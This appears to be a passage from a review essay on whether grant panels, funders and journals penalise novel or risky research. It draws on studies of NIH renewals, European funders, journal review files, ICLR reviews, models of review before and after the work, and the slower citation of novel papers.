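Neither experiment included a live discussion. For *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, Oxley (2025) observed 75 panels over three years and interviewed 82 of their members. The panels worked for five funders in national, Nordic and European competitions. Oxley reports that members paid more attention to faults than to potential and preferred certain outcomes to uncertain ones. Discussion often strengthened both tendencies. Psychologists call this group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking to each other.

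Oxley also found that members focused on faults even more when funders' scoring instructions described a top proposal as one without faults. Low success rates had a similar effect, because members who could fund very few proposals came to see their job as eliminating applications. These findings are observational, so other differences between the competitions may explain part of the pattern. Discussion can also lower a score for a good reason, when one member points out a real problem that the others had missed.

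The results from Lane and colleagues suggest one way sharing opinions could lead to caution. Suppose one proposal receives a 6 and a 4, and another receives two 5s, so both average 5. The reviewers then see each other's scores and revise their own by the average amounts in the full sample. The 6 drops to 5.24 and the 4 rises to 4.45, so the first proposal's average falls to about 4.85. The second proposal stays at 5 and now ranks higher. With the estimates for middle scores, the first proposal would fall only to about 4.97. A funder could avoid the effect by using the scores reviewers gave before seeing anyone else's.

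In this example the first proposal loses because reviewers disagree about it. Novel proposals would suffer in the same way only if reviewers disagreed about them more than about other proposals, which Boudreau and colleagues did not find. Gallo and Schmaling found more disagreement about riskier proposals, so sharing scores seems more likely to hurt risky proposals than novel ones.

### Fear of looking lenient

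Scientists learn to criticise each other's work, and a reviewer who praises a flawed proposal may look careless. Lane and colleagues suggest this as one reason criticism might carry extra weight, but their experiments were not designed to test it. Reviewers were anonymous to each other and to the applicants, whose names were also hidden. They still lowered their scores after seeing criticism, so the effect evidently does not require colleagues to know who the reviewer is.

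Reviewers may still have worried about their reputations, because the organisers received their scores and explanations. They may also want to think of themselves as rigorous even when nobody is watching. Some reviewers wanted to agree with more favourable colleagues. One blamed a low first score on a lack of expertise and raised it to match the others' enthusiasm. To isolate the effect of fear of looking lenient, researchers would have to randomise which reviewers' names the rest of the panel could see, and none of these studies did. The fear could matter more in the panels Oxley observed, where members discussed proposals with one another, but observation cannot distinguish its effect from that of honest persuasion.

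### Whether any of this is a penalty on novelty

Mueller and colleagues chose an idea that people considered novel but did not compare it with a less novel one. Lee and colleagues also used only creative ideas. Lane and colleagues asked reviewers to rate innovation but did not test whether criticism hurt innovative proposals more, and they acknowledge that they did not measure risk directly. Gallo and Schmaling deliberately kept novelty constant.

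Giving more weight to faults could even hurt unoriginal work, because some of the reviewers in the second competition treated a lack of novelty as a fault. They complained that a proposal was "not so original" or that other researchers were already doing similar studies. A focus on faults penalizes novelty only if reviewers can see more faults in novel proposals. This may often be true, because a new approach has less earlier work to support it and its problems are harder to rule out in advance. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of proposals with equally sound methods and different degrees of novelty, then randomly choosing which reviewers see criticism of them.

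## What funding records show about risky and novel projects

The experiments described so far took place in small competitions or online. Large funders' records cover thousands of real decisions, so they can show whether risky or novel work wins less money. On the whole, risky projects do worse, while the results for novelty depend on how researchers measure it. Because risk and novelty were not randomly assigned, these records are weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be.

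### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

The R01 is the NIH's standard grant for scientists who run laboratories. When its term ends, the scientist can compete to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 of these terms between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45% of them. They used the papers from each term to estimate how much risk the scientist had taken, then compared renewal rates by level of risk.

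Since scientists have no agreed measure of risk, they used four:

- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap between the citation percentiles of a grant's most cited and least cited papers, because risky work should produce both hits and flops.
- **Disruptiveness:** the disruption score of the grant's most disruptive paper, as a percentile of all PubMed papers from that year.
- **Departure from earlier work:** the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
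- **Distance from the field:** the share of keyword pairs that no other scientist funded through the same institute and review committee that year had used in a grant summary.

The table gives renewal rates in percentage points above or below the rate for the middle 80%. They are adjusted for the scientist's age, gender, degree, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution and review committee. For disruptiveness, the tenths are of all PubMed papers rather than of the grants.

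| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap | Gap after also adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruptiveness | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Departure from earlier work | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Distance from the field | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A gap of 9.5 points is large when the average renewal rate is about 46%. But the two largest gaps shrink by more than half after adjusting for how many papers the scientist published and in which journals. The most disruptive grants then have a renewal rate 0.8 points higher than the middle group's, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the high renewal rate of the least disruptive grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that neither estimate is clearly right. Without the adjustment, the effect of risk may be mixed with the effect of the scientist's ability. But adjusting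 may remove part of the penalty, because risky work can lead to weak publications, which can then prevent a renewal.

Another problem with the measure of extreme outcomes is that it counts a grant as safe if its papers are at the 85th and 95th percentiles of long-run citations, but as risky if they are at the 20th and 95th. The committee could not yet see these citations, but it could read the papers, and it may simply have preferred work that was consistently good.

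The NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers were more novel, and this premium was about as large as the penalty on risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared together in PubMed within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty hardly changed the risk penalty. Committees therefore seem to have liked new topics but been wary of scientists who left their own specialty or whose results were uneven. They were also judging novel work that had already led to publications, whereas reviewers in the medical school competition saw only ideas.

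### Why the penalty could be larger or smaller than it looks

Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only grants that the NIH had already funded once. If reviewers had turned down the riskiest proposals at the start, the funded grants would be safer than the full set of applications. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some risky projects that failed completely. Scientists who expect reviewers to dislike risk may never apply. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the penalty.

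The penalty could be smaller on first applications than on renewals. A committee considering a renewal knows whether the project succeeded, so a funder might back risky projects at first and then stop funding those that failed. In a 2023 Brookings paper, Azoulay proposed using the NIH's records of all applications to test whether the penalty exists in a grant's first cycle.

Some grants also go unrenewed because the scientist did not apply. The researchers think most scientists do apply, since the NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015 and 35.9% of the grants in their sample won renewal that year. But these figures cover slightly different sets of grants, and a scientist who applies twice has two chances, so the similarity is weak evidence that nearly everyone applied. Scientists who have changed direction may not apply for renewal because they can seek a new grant for the new topic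 instead. Their lower renewal rate would then look like a penalty for departing from earlier work, even if reviewers had no objection to the change.

The researchers found that, for all four measures, unmeasured differences between grants could explain the results only if they mattered at least as much as everything the study had adjusted for. That is reassuring, but the researchers never saw the renewal proposals, so they could not adjust for proposal quality. They describe their findings as associations and do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

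### Evidence that the penalty is too large

Renewing risky grants less often could be good policy if risky work produced less of value. Azoulay and Greenblatt tested this by counting how often patents cited papers from grants the NIH renewed. They relied on the economist Gary Becker's argument that if a committee holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who meet it should do better on average.

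Patents cited papers from the most disruptive grants about 2.1 times as often as papers from the middle group, and cited papers from the least disruptive grants about half as often. Grants with extreme outcomes received 46% more patent citations than the middle group, and grants that departed most from the scientist's earlier work received 36% more. Grants furthest from the field received 16% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

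Some of this may be circular, because the researchers calculated extreme outcomes and disruptiveness from citations to the same papers, and inventors are probably more likely to notice a paper that many scientists cite. After they adjusted for publications, the grants with the most extreme outcomes no longer had an advantage, and those with the least extreme outcomes received 64% more patent citations than the middle group. The result for departing from earlier work is more convincing, because that measure does not use citations and the advantage grew to 66% after the same adjustment.

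Becker's argument also applies most directly to borderline cases, but these figures are averages over all renewed grants. Risky grants could do better on average because of a few outstanding projects that any committee would have renewed. The committees could recognise useful work to some extent, since renewed grants averaged 11.5 patent citations and those not renewed averaged 6.2.

Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, found a similar pattern in ordinary citations. They measured how unusual the topics of NIH and US National Science Foundation grants were compared with those the same agency had funded in the previous two years. Going from the least to the most novel grant possible was associated with about 17 more citations per article at the NIH and 47 more at the National Science Foundation. They had no data on rejected proposals,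 so they could not test whether reviewers had held novel ones to a higher standard.

Azoulay and Greenblatt have another reason to think the penalty is excessive. Funders should learn the most from supporting risky projects when the scientist or research area is new, because that is when they know least about what such projects might be worth. But the penalty was generally larger in those cases. For grants of below-average novelty, moving from no new keyword pairs to all new ones, relative to the scientist's earlier work, was associated with a renewal rate 16 percentage points lower. For more novel grants, the difference was 25 points. On the measures of extreme outcomes and disruptiveness, however, novelty made little or no difference to the penalty.

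### Scientists with a record of novel work

European researchers have studied rejected applications as well as funded ones, but they mostly measured the novelty of the applicants' earlier papers because they could not read the proposals. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union created in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. The council reminded its panels of this mission, but one panel member warned applicants in a 2021 interview not to be fooled by the motto and to remember feasibility.

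The main analysis covered about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. About 14% of applicants had published at least one paper in the previous five years that ranked in the top 1% of its field for novelty, by the measure of new journal pairs described earlier. In the raw figures, these applicants were about as likely to win a grant as the others. After adjustment for number of publications, highly cited papers, country, field and other factors, they were less likely to win. For an applicant with a 10% chance, close to the average, the estimate implies a fall to about 7%. By the same calculation, a very highly cited paper would raise the chance to about 20%.

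As in the medical school competition, the penalty appears only after adjustment, but here the adjustment is easier to defend. A scientist with 50 papers has more chances to produce a very novel one than a scientist with five, and is also more likely to win a grant, so the unadjusted comparison probably understates any penalty for novelty. Adjusting for highly cited papers made almost no difference.

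The penalty was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues counted papers in the top 5% for novelty, and smaller again when they looked for unusual journal pairs instead of new ones. It was larger for early-career scientists. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside top institutions. Early-career applicants who were rejected at the final stage later produced fewer highly novel papers. The researchers cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded, although not getting the money could have had the same effect.

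The estimates from Switzerland are larger but less precise. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) studied all 255 applications made between 2008 and 2012 to Sinergia, a programme for teams pursuing breakthroughs. It counted a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that had never been cited together before, and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair within five years.

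After adjustments, applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale (standard error 0.35) and were 31 percentage points less likely to win funding (standard error 8.5). The overall success rate was 45%. But only about 35 applications had a novel leader, and about ten of these won. Without adjustments, the gap in funding rates was about 18 points, so the true effect may well be smaller than 31 points.

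Teams with up to a third novel scientists had no detectable disadvantage, but teams with more than two thirds had a 32-point lower chance of funding. The average share of novel scientists was high among both the worst-graded applications and the 22 with the top grade, so the committee evidently thought highly of some of these teams. Ayoubi and colleagues also found that novel scientists were about 15% more likely than others to apply, which is evidence against the idea that they stay away because they expect rejection.

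Ayoubi and Pezzoni later acknowledged that they had not shown whether the panels were wrong, and reported that the funder had since made its requirements for novelty more explicit. Both European studies are also limited because scientists with novel records may propose routine projects, and scientists with conventional records may propose novel ones. The panels could have been reacting to an applicant's unusual career even if they thought well of the idea.

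### New ideas and novel proposals

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (2020) measured the age of ideas in biomedical research by when their keywords first came into use. According to Franzoni and Veugelers's summary of the results in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (2025), the NIH was most likely to support work on ideas seven to ten years old, and less likely to support work on newer or older ones. Its support for work on the newest ideas had also declined over several decades. This suggests a preference for ideas that others have already tested, though the age of an idea is only one sign of novelty. For example, a project that combines two old ideas for the first time is novel, while one that applies a recent method in an obvious way may not be.

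Franzoni and Veugelers also describe the most direct evidence from a large funder, a 2026 study by Feliciani and colleagues. It used the text of proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation over ten years, including rejected ones. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score in the same call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals on average, so the relative reduction was 7% to 9%. This penalty is much smaller than the Swiss estimate and seems to arise in discussion, which fits Oxley's observation that panels often become more cautious as they talk.

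### Where the records agree and where the measures differ

The studies agree most about extreme cases. The ERC penalty was largest for the most novel 1% of papers, and the Swiss penalty fell on teams made up mostly of novel scientists, which fits the pattern in the medical school competition. Reputation also seems to offer some protection. Young ERC applicants and new NIH investigators faced larger penalties. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) cites a Japanese study in which projects with competitive grants were more novel than those with internal university funding among high-status scientists, but less novel among low-status scientists.

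Reviews of this literature have tended to overstate the evidence of bias against innovative research. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, assessed 105 papers and wrote in their abstract that the strongest evidence on effectiveness pointed to such a bias. Yet their summary table rates that evidence as only "suggestive", lower than the evidence that reviewers disagree with one another. Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that the evidence consistently shows a disadvantage for projects and scientists with the features of breakthrough research. This is fair for risk, but their summary of Azoulay and Greenblatt omits the higher renewal rates for novel work. They also count as evidence a French programme in which scientists with novel records were no more likely to win than others, which shows a lack of reward for novelty rather than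 a penalty.

Much of the disagreement about novelty comes from differences in how researchers define it. Zhuang and Acuna treated distance from other recently funded grants as novelty, while Azoulay and Greenblatt treated something very similar as risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure of novelty includes combinations up to three years old, so a high score may partly reflect joining a growing topic early. The European measures count only entirely new journal pairs, and they apply to the scientist rather than the project.

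The NIH appears to favour new work in one study and somewhat older ideas in another. The choice of measure does not fully explain the difference, because Azoulay and Greenblatt report that novelty was still associated with higher renewal rates when they counted only combinations from the past year. The stage of review may also matter. Committees could be reluctant to fund the newest ideas in first applications but glad to renew the ones that worked, in which case both findings would be correct. Testing this would require the NIH's records of rejected first applications.

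## Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

Unlike funders, which mostly judge research that nobody has done yet, journals can read the results. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that journals favored novel work. Two publishers gave them confidential review files for 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and for 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals in 2018. The files included rejected manuscripts, which most studies of journals lack.

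The researchers used Uzzi and colleagues' measures, which base a manuscript's novelty on its more unusual pairs of cited journals and its conventionality on its median pair. They adjusted for the journal, the year, and the number of authors, references and different journals cited. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6), against an average acceptance rate of 32%. The difference was larger for conventionality, with journals accepting the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth.

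A manuscript can score high on both novelty and conventionality if most of its references are ordinary and a few are odd. Such manuscripts generally did best. *Cell* was an exception, because it accepted conventional manuscripts less often.

### Editors account for most of the premium

Editors sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts to outside reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The difference was 14.5 points at *Cell* and 4 points at the physics journals, where it could have been due to chance.

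Across the journals with data on outside reviewers' recommendations, novelty had no strong relation to whether a reviewer recommended rejection. Reviewers for the physics journals somewhat favoured novelty, and gave the most novel fifth of manuscripts a positive recommendation 5.8 percentage points more often.

Novel manuscripts also had an advantage in editors' final decisions. Among manuscripts with equally positive reviews, the acceptance rate was 7.0 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the difference was 18.1 points, which Teplitskiy and colleagues say could at least double a manuscript's chances at a selective journal.

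Reviewers may account for some of this final premium. The researchers counted every recommendation other than rejection as positive, so "accept" and "major revisions" had the same value. If reviewers asked for smaller changes to novel manuscripts, editors would have read more favourable reports than the data show. This coarse coding also weakens the finding that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others.

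Reviewers were less enthusiastic than editors about novel manuscripts, but they did not rate them lower than conventional ones. This is evidence against the common complaint that reviewers reject new ideas to protect their own.

### What kind of novelty earns it

The 5.9-point premium applies to manuscripts that are alike in other ways, but novel manuscripts usually differ from conventional ones in ways that lower their chances of acceptance. For example, they tend to have greater breadth, the number of different journals a manuscript cites relative to the length of its reference list. Each standard deviation of breadth was associated with a 4.6-point lower acceptance rate. Breadth and novelty had a correlation of 0.50, so the most novel fifth of manuscripts would typically be about 1.4 standard deviations broader than the least novel fifth. That difference would lower their acceptance rate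 by about 6 points, enough to cancel the premium.

Novel manuscripts also tend to be less conventional, which would further reduce their chances of acceptance. Authors who draw on distant fields throughout a paper may therefore find it harder to get the paper accepted than the main result suggests. Authors who add a few unusual sources to work firmly within a field benefit most clearly. At *Cell*, however, breadth made almost no difference to acceptance and conventionality was a disadvantage, so novel manuscripts probably had an advantage there.

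### Missing manuscripts and altered reference lists

Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly calculated novelty from published papers, so they had to find where rejected manuscripts were eventually published. At *Cell* they could not trace 46.1% of rejected manuscripts, compared with 4.9% of accepted ones. For the physics journals, they started with 44,350 manuscripts and could analyse only 6,785.

These gaps could create an apparent premium where none exists. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 conventional manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If researchers can trace 40 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 50 of the rejected conventional ones, the acceptance rates will seem to be 33% and 29%. This difference of nearly 5 points would appear only because rejected novel work was harder to find. Nobody knows whether it was in fact harder or easier to find, and if it was easier, the true premium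 would be larger than the estimate.

Revision is a smaller problem, though reviewers may ask authors to cite other work, which changes the novelty score. The researchers had both the submitted and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts, and the two versions' novelty scores had a correlation of 0.75. Novelty at submission also predicted acceptance in this group. But all of these manuscripts had been published somewhere, so these results provide little evidence about the missing ones.

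Authors who expect editors to distrust novel work may send a leading journal only their strongest novel manuscripts. Editors could then accept a larger share of these because they are better. The evidence on whether they are better is mixed. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of novelty was associated with roughly 22% more citations in the first year. In a smaller sample with five years of citations, novel manuscripts received fewer citations, though that result depended on the statistical adjustments. Reviewers did not rate novel manuscripts as clearly better, but they saw only the ones that editors had selected.

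The study is therefore good evidence against a large, general penalty at these journals, but weaker evidence that novelty itself causes editors to accept a paper. Teplitskiy limits the conclusion to finished work, saying in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage earlier, when nobody knows whether they will work.

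### What reviewers call novel

A reference list cannot show whether reviewers thought a manuscript was new. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes reviews of accepted and rejected papers. In 2022 and 2023, it asked reviewers to give each paper one score for technical novelty and significance and another for empirical novelty and significance.

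These scores are hard to separate from a general opinion of the paper. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, selected the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers on which reviewers agreed. The conference accepted the high-scoring papers and rejected the low-scoring ones in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty.

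Reviewers who admire a paper may give it high marks for everything, which is a more likely explanation for this than an enormous premium on novelty. Liu and Zhai found some support for this explanation when they tested a program that uses a language model to rate a paper's novelty after reading it alongside related work. The program's ratings correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' technical novelty scores. The correlation hardly changed when they gave the program related work for a different paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone. The program seems to have measured overall quality instead of novelty. However, Liu and Zhai chose extreme cases, which probably made the overlap between quality and novelty look larger than it is for ordinary papers.

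Later work has built the same overlap into its data. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) used a language model to find remarks about novelty in reviews from ICLR 2026. A paper counted as highly novel only if most reviewers remarked favourably on its novelty, it was accepted, and it ranked in the top tenth of its area. Papers of low novelty had to be rejected and rank in the bottom tenth. These criteria provide clear examples for testing software, but they exclude all rejected papers that reviewers called novel, which are needed to look for a penalty.

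Reviewers also seem to mean different things by novelty. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,473 ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023. Papers with more tables and figures and more recent references tended to receive higher scores for empirical novelty. Scores for technical novelty tended to be higher for papers with fewer tables and figures, and had almost no relation to the age of the references. These are only correlations, and a theoretical paper naturally has fewer tables. But rewarding recent references is quite different from rewarding an unusual pair of journals.

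Presentation may also affect how reviewers judge novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, which publishes many of its reviews. Among papers with highly unusual references, those whose authors promoted their contribution more strongly received more favourable comments on novelty. The journal had accepted all of these papers, so the result cannot show whether promotion helps a novel manuscript get accepted.

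### Longer handling times

Journals may take longer to accept novel manuscripts. *Bias against scientific novelty* (Liang, Mao and Li, 2023) examined 778,345 articles from 1,159 journals and found that more disruptive papers spent longer between submission and acceptance. The researchers' summary of the study, *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?* (2022), reports that the predicted time rose from 100 to 137 days as the disruption score rose from −0.1 to 0.1. Prestigious authors generally waited less time for acceptance, but their advantage was smaller for more disruptive papers. The researchers suggest that reviewers rely less on an author's reputation when a paper challenges the reviewers' own beliefs.

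The study by Liang and colleagues does not contradict the findings from the 49 journals. They call their measure novelty, but it measures disruption, and Li and colleagues found that papers with unusual references tend to be less disruptive. Liang and colleagues also studied only accepted papers. A journal that quickly rejects difficult manuscripts will have short handling times for the papers it publishes, so longer times could mean that a journal gives such manuscripts several chances.

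Handling time also includes the months that authors spend on revisions, and an ambitious paper may take longer to revise. Hostile reviews do not seem to explain much of the variation. In *Which Review Aspect Has a Greater Impact on the Duration of Open Peer Review*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relation between negative comments and longer review at *Nature Communications*. A 37-day delay still harms authors if a competitor publishes first, but much less than a rejection does.

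### Why results can persuade a sceptic

Grant reviewers and journals could treat the same idea differently even if neither were biased. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, show this with a mathematical model. They assume that scientists value research when it changes what people believe. The value of an experiment is then

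value = sum over possible results of (probability of the result × value of the change in belief)

Gross (2023), in the slides *Peer review, risky research, and the incentives scientists face*, reduces the model to two questions about whose beliefs are used to predict the result and whose beliefs the result will change. A scientist planning a paper predicts the result from their own beliefs and estimates how much it would change other people's. A reviewer reading a proposal predicts the result from the reviewer's own beliefs, so the scientist's private confidence doesn't affect the prediction.

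Suppose a scientist is 90% sure that a surprising claim is true and wants to run an experiment that will settle it. One reviewer is a sceptic who gives the claim a 10% chance, and another is undecided at 50%. Under one scoring rule that Gross and Bergstrom use, the value of a change in belief is the square of its size. If the claim is true, the sceptic moves from 0.1 to 1, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it is false, the sceptic moves from 0.1 to 0, which is worth 0.1² = 0.01. The undecided reviewer moves by 0.5 either way, which is worth 0.5² = 0.25.

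Before the experiment, the sceptic expects the finished paper to be worth 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The scientist expects it to be worth 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73 to the sceptic.

| Judgement | Value to the sceptic | Value to the undecided reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own forecasts, before the work | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Scientist's forecast for the finished paper | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
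| After a result that confirms the claim | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| After a result that refutes the claim | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Suppose the scientist could also study a question on which everyone is undecided, worth 0.25 to both reviewers before and after the work. The panel would prefer this project to the first (0.25 to 0.17), but a scientist who cared only about publication would prefer the first (0.49 to 0.25). So review after the work rewards scientists for challenging a belief they think is wrong, while review before the work steers them towards questions that reviewers consider open.

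The panel may not have made a mistake. If the sceptic's 10% estimate is accurate, ten such projects would produce one success worth 0.81 to the sceptic and nine failures worth 0.01 each, an average of 0.09. A journal would be most impressed by the success.

Results do not persuade everyone, because experiments can be wrong. Suppose an experiment gives the right answer 90% of the time. After a positive result, a reviewer who thought the claim had a 10% chance of being true would raise that to 50%, but one who started at 1% would rise only to about 8% and could reasonably suspect a fluke. In the model, scientists therefore do best by challenging beliefs that their colleagues hold firmly but not with near certainty.

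Panels could also ask reviewers how much their colleagues would learn. In the example, the sceptic expects the undecided reviewer to gain 0.25, and the undecided reviewer expects the sceptic to gain 0.41. The average is 0.33, so the surprising claim now scores higher than the open question. Gross and Bergstrom give a more extreme case, in which 70% of researchers are certain that Mars has no life and 30% are certain that it does. Each expects to learn nothing from a decisive test, so the proposal is worth 0 if they count only their own learning, but 0.42 on average if they count everyone's.

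### How well the model fits the evidence

Teplitskiy and colleagues offer this model to explain why their results differ from those of grant studies. It also fits the NIH records, where committees renewing grants could see earlier results and were more likely to renew novel work. But the model is about surprising claims, whereas the journal study measured unusual references, and a paper can combine distant fields without contradicting anyone. The model also doesn't explain why editors would reward novelty more than reviewers do, since both can read the results.

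Gross and Bergstrom's model cannot easily explain the medical school competition either, where the most novel proposals scored lower even though reviewers were supposed to assume that the work would succeed. The reviewers may have ignored the instruction, or had some of the biases that the model leaves out. The model also treats each experiment as a single decision about questions of equal importance, with no competition for a limited number of grants.

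Researchers could test the model by studying Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's design and can accept the study before the results exist. The model implies that this format would push scientists towards safer questions, although Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that it may be worthwhile because it discourages selective reporting.

Reviewing research after it is done also discourages risk. In a second model, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) assume that the scientific community can see what people publish but not how hard they worked or how risky their project was. A scientist with nothing to publish may have attempted something difficult or may have done very little. To encourage effort, the community has to give much larger rewards to scientists who publish than to those who do not. But risky projects are more likely to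 leave scientists with nothing to publish, so the same rewards make safe projects more attractive. Very large rewards for major discoveries could overcome this, but they would make scientists' careers so insecure that scientists would be worse off overall.

If this is right, scientists would still avoid many risky projects even if a journal welcomed every surprising result it received. Submission records would not reveal the problem, because projects that failed or seemed too risky to start never became manuscripts.

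## How long novel papers wait for citations

After a journal publishes a novel paper, other scientists have to notice it and find a use for it. On average, the most novel papers are cited less than others for the first two years and more from the fourth year on. A few papers attract few citations for decades, often until a new technique or application makes them useful. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that anyone resisted an idea, but it puts novel work at a disadvantage when evaluators count early citations.

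### A slow start and a strong finish

Wang and colleagues followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years and measured novelty by new pairs of cited journals. They counted each paper once in every field it belonged to, which gave about 1.04 million observations. Just over half of the 11% with a new pair had only one. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had a new pair but a lower score. The median highly novel paper had seven new pairs.

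They compared both groups with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. Citations to highly novel papers varied more. These papers had 18% higher odds of ending up in the most cited tenth of their field, rather than the middle 80%, and 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth.

The table shows how the odds of being among the top 1% most cited papers in a field differed between papers with new pairs and papers with none. The first year is 2001.

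| Years of citations counted | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −27% |
| 2 | −19% | −25% |
| 3 | −10% | −3% |
| 4 | −7% | +15% |
| 5 | −4% | +17% |
| 10 | +9% | +43% |
| 15 | +13% | +57% |

Highly novel papers had a statistically significant advantage from the fourth year, and moderately novel ones only from the ninth. Even the largest advantage is modest. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a similar but highly novel paper has about a 1.6% chance. Some highly novel papers took much longer than four years. For instance, Wang and colleagues reported in a 2017 draft that the 2004 paper on tracing nerve cells, described earlier, did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012.

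Wang and colleagues argue that differences in quality could not easily explain this pattern. If novel papers were worse than others, they should not do so well in the long run, and better papers should not start so slowly. A mixture of very good and very bad papers would not explain it either, because the very good ones should attract citations from the start.

The measure of novelty is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues counted a new journal pair only if another paper reused it within three years, though they report similar results without this condition. Bornmann and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared two measures with labels experts had given biomedical papers, such as "new finding". A measure based on the one by Uzzi and colleagues mostly agreed with the labels, but the comparison led the researchers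 to question the one Wang and colleagues used. The slow start is therefore well established for papers with new journal pairs, but less so for papers that experts would call original.

### Credit from other fields

Highly novel papers owed their long-run success to citations from outside their own field. When Wang and colleagues counted only those citations, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of reaching the top 1% than papers with no new pairs. When they counted only citations from within the paper's own field, highly novel papers had no advantage, and moderately novel papers had about 10% lower odds.

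One of their examples is a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Its authors connected research on the drug with research on how cells switch genes off, and found that the drug blocks an enzyme involved in that process. Scientists already knew that blocking this enzyme could stop cancer cells from multiplying, so the paper led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

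Citations from other fields take longer to arrive for all papers. This explains only part of the delay, because highly novel papers were also less likely to be among the most cited within their own field for the first seven years. After that, the difference disappeared.

Wang and colleagues say that novel papers' weak reception in their own fields is consistent with resistance from established schools of thought. It is also consistent with specialists having less immediate use for a paper that is partly about another subject. Citation counts cannot show which explanation is right, though a lack of citations may be a better sign of neglect than of opposition, because scientists who openly attack a paper usually cite it.

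Papers that draw on several fields also tend to reach their citation peak late, even when their combinations are not new. In *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) divided papers into thirds by how widely their references ranged across distant fields. Average yearly citations peaked after seven years for the most interdisciplinary third and after three years for the least. The gap was much smaller when they looked at individual papers, which peaked after an average of 8.6 years for the most interdisciplinary 5% and 7.1 years for the least. Heavily cited papers dominate a group's average, so the first comparison probably exaggerates how much longer a typical interdisciplinary paper waits.

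Reputation does not seem to remove the delay. Zhang and colleagues found that even among papers by prominent scientists in prestigious journals, interdisciplinary work took about 3% longer to reach its peak. The gap was smaller for papers that also relied heavily on conventional combinations of sources, possibly because specialists could more easily see how to use such papers.

### Early citations as a yardstick

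A committee that judges scientists by early citations can penalise novel work even if it doesn't dislike new ideas. Highly novel papers look less successful than conventional ones when citations are counted over two years, but more successful when they are counted over 15. Wang and colleagues recommend counting for longer than two or three years, but this does little for young scientists, whose papers have not been out long enough.

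The same problem affects the Journal Impact Factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. Evaluators often use it to judge individual papers. After adjustments, highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of journals that published papers with no new pairs. For moderately novel papers, the difference was about 10%.

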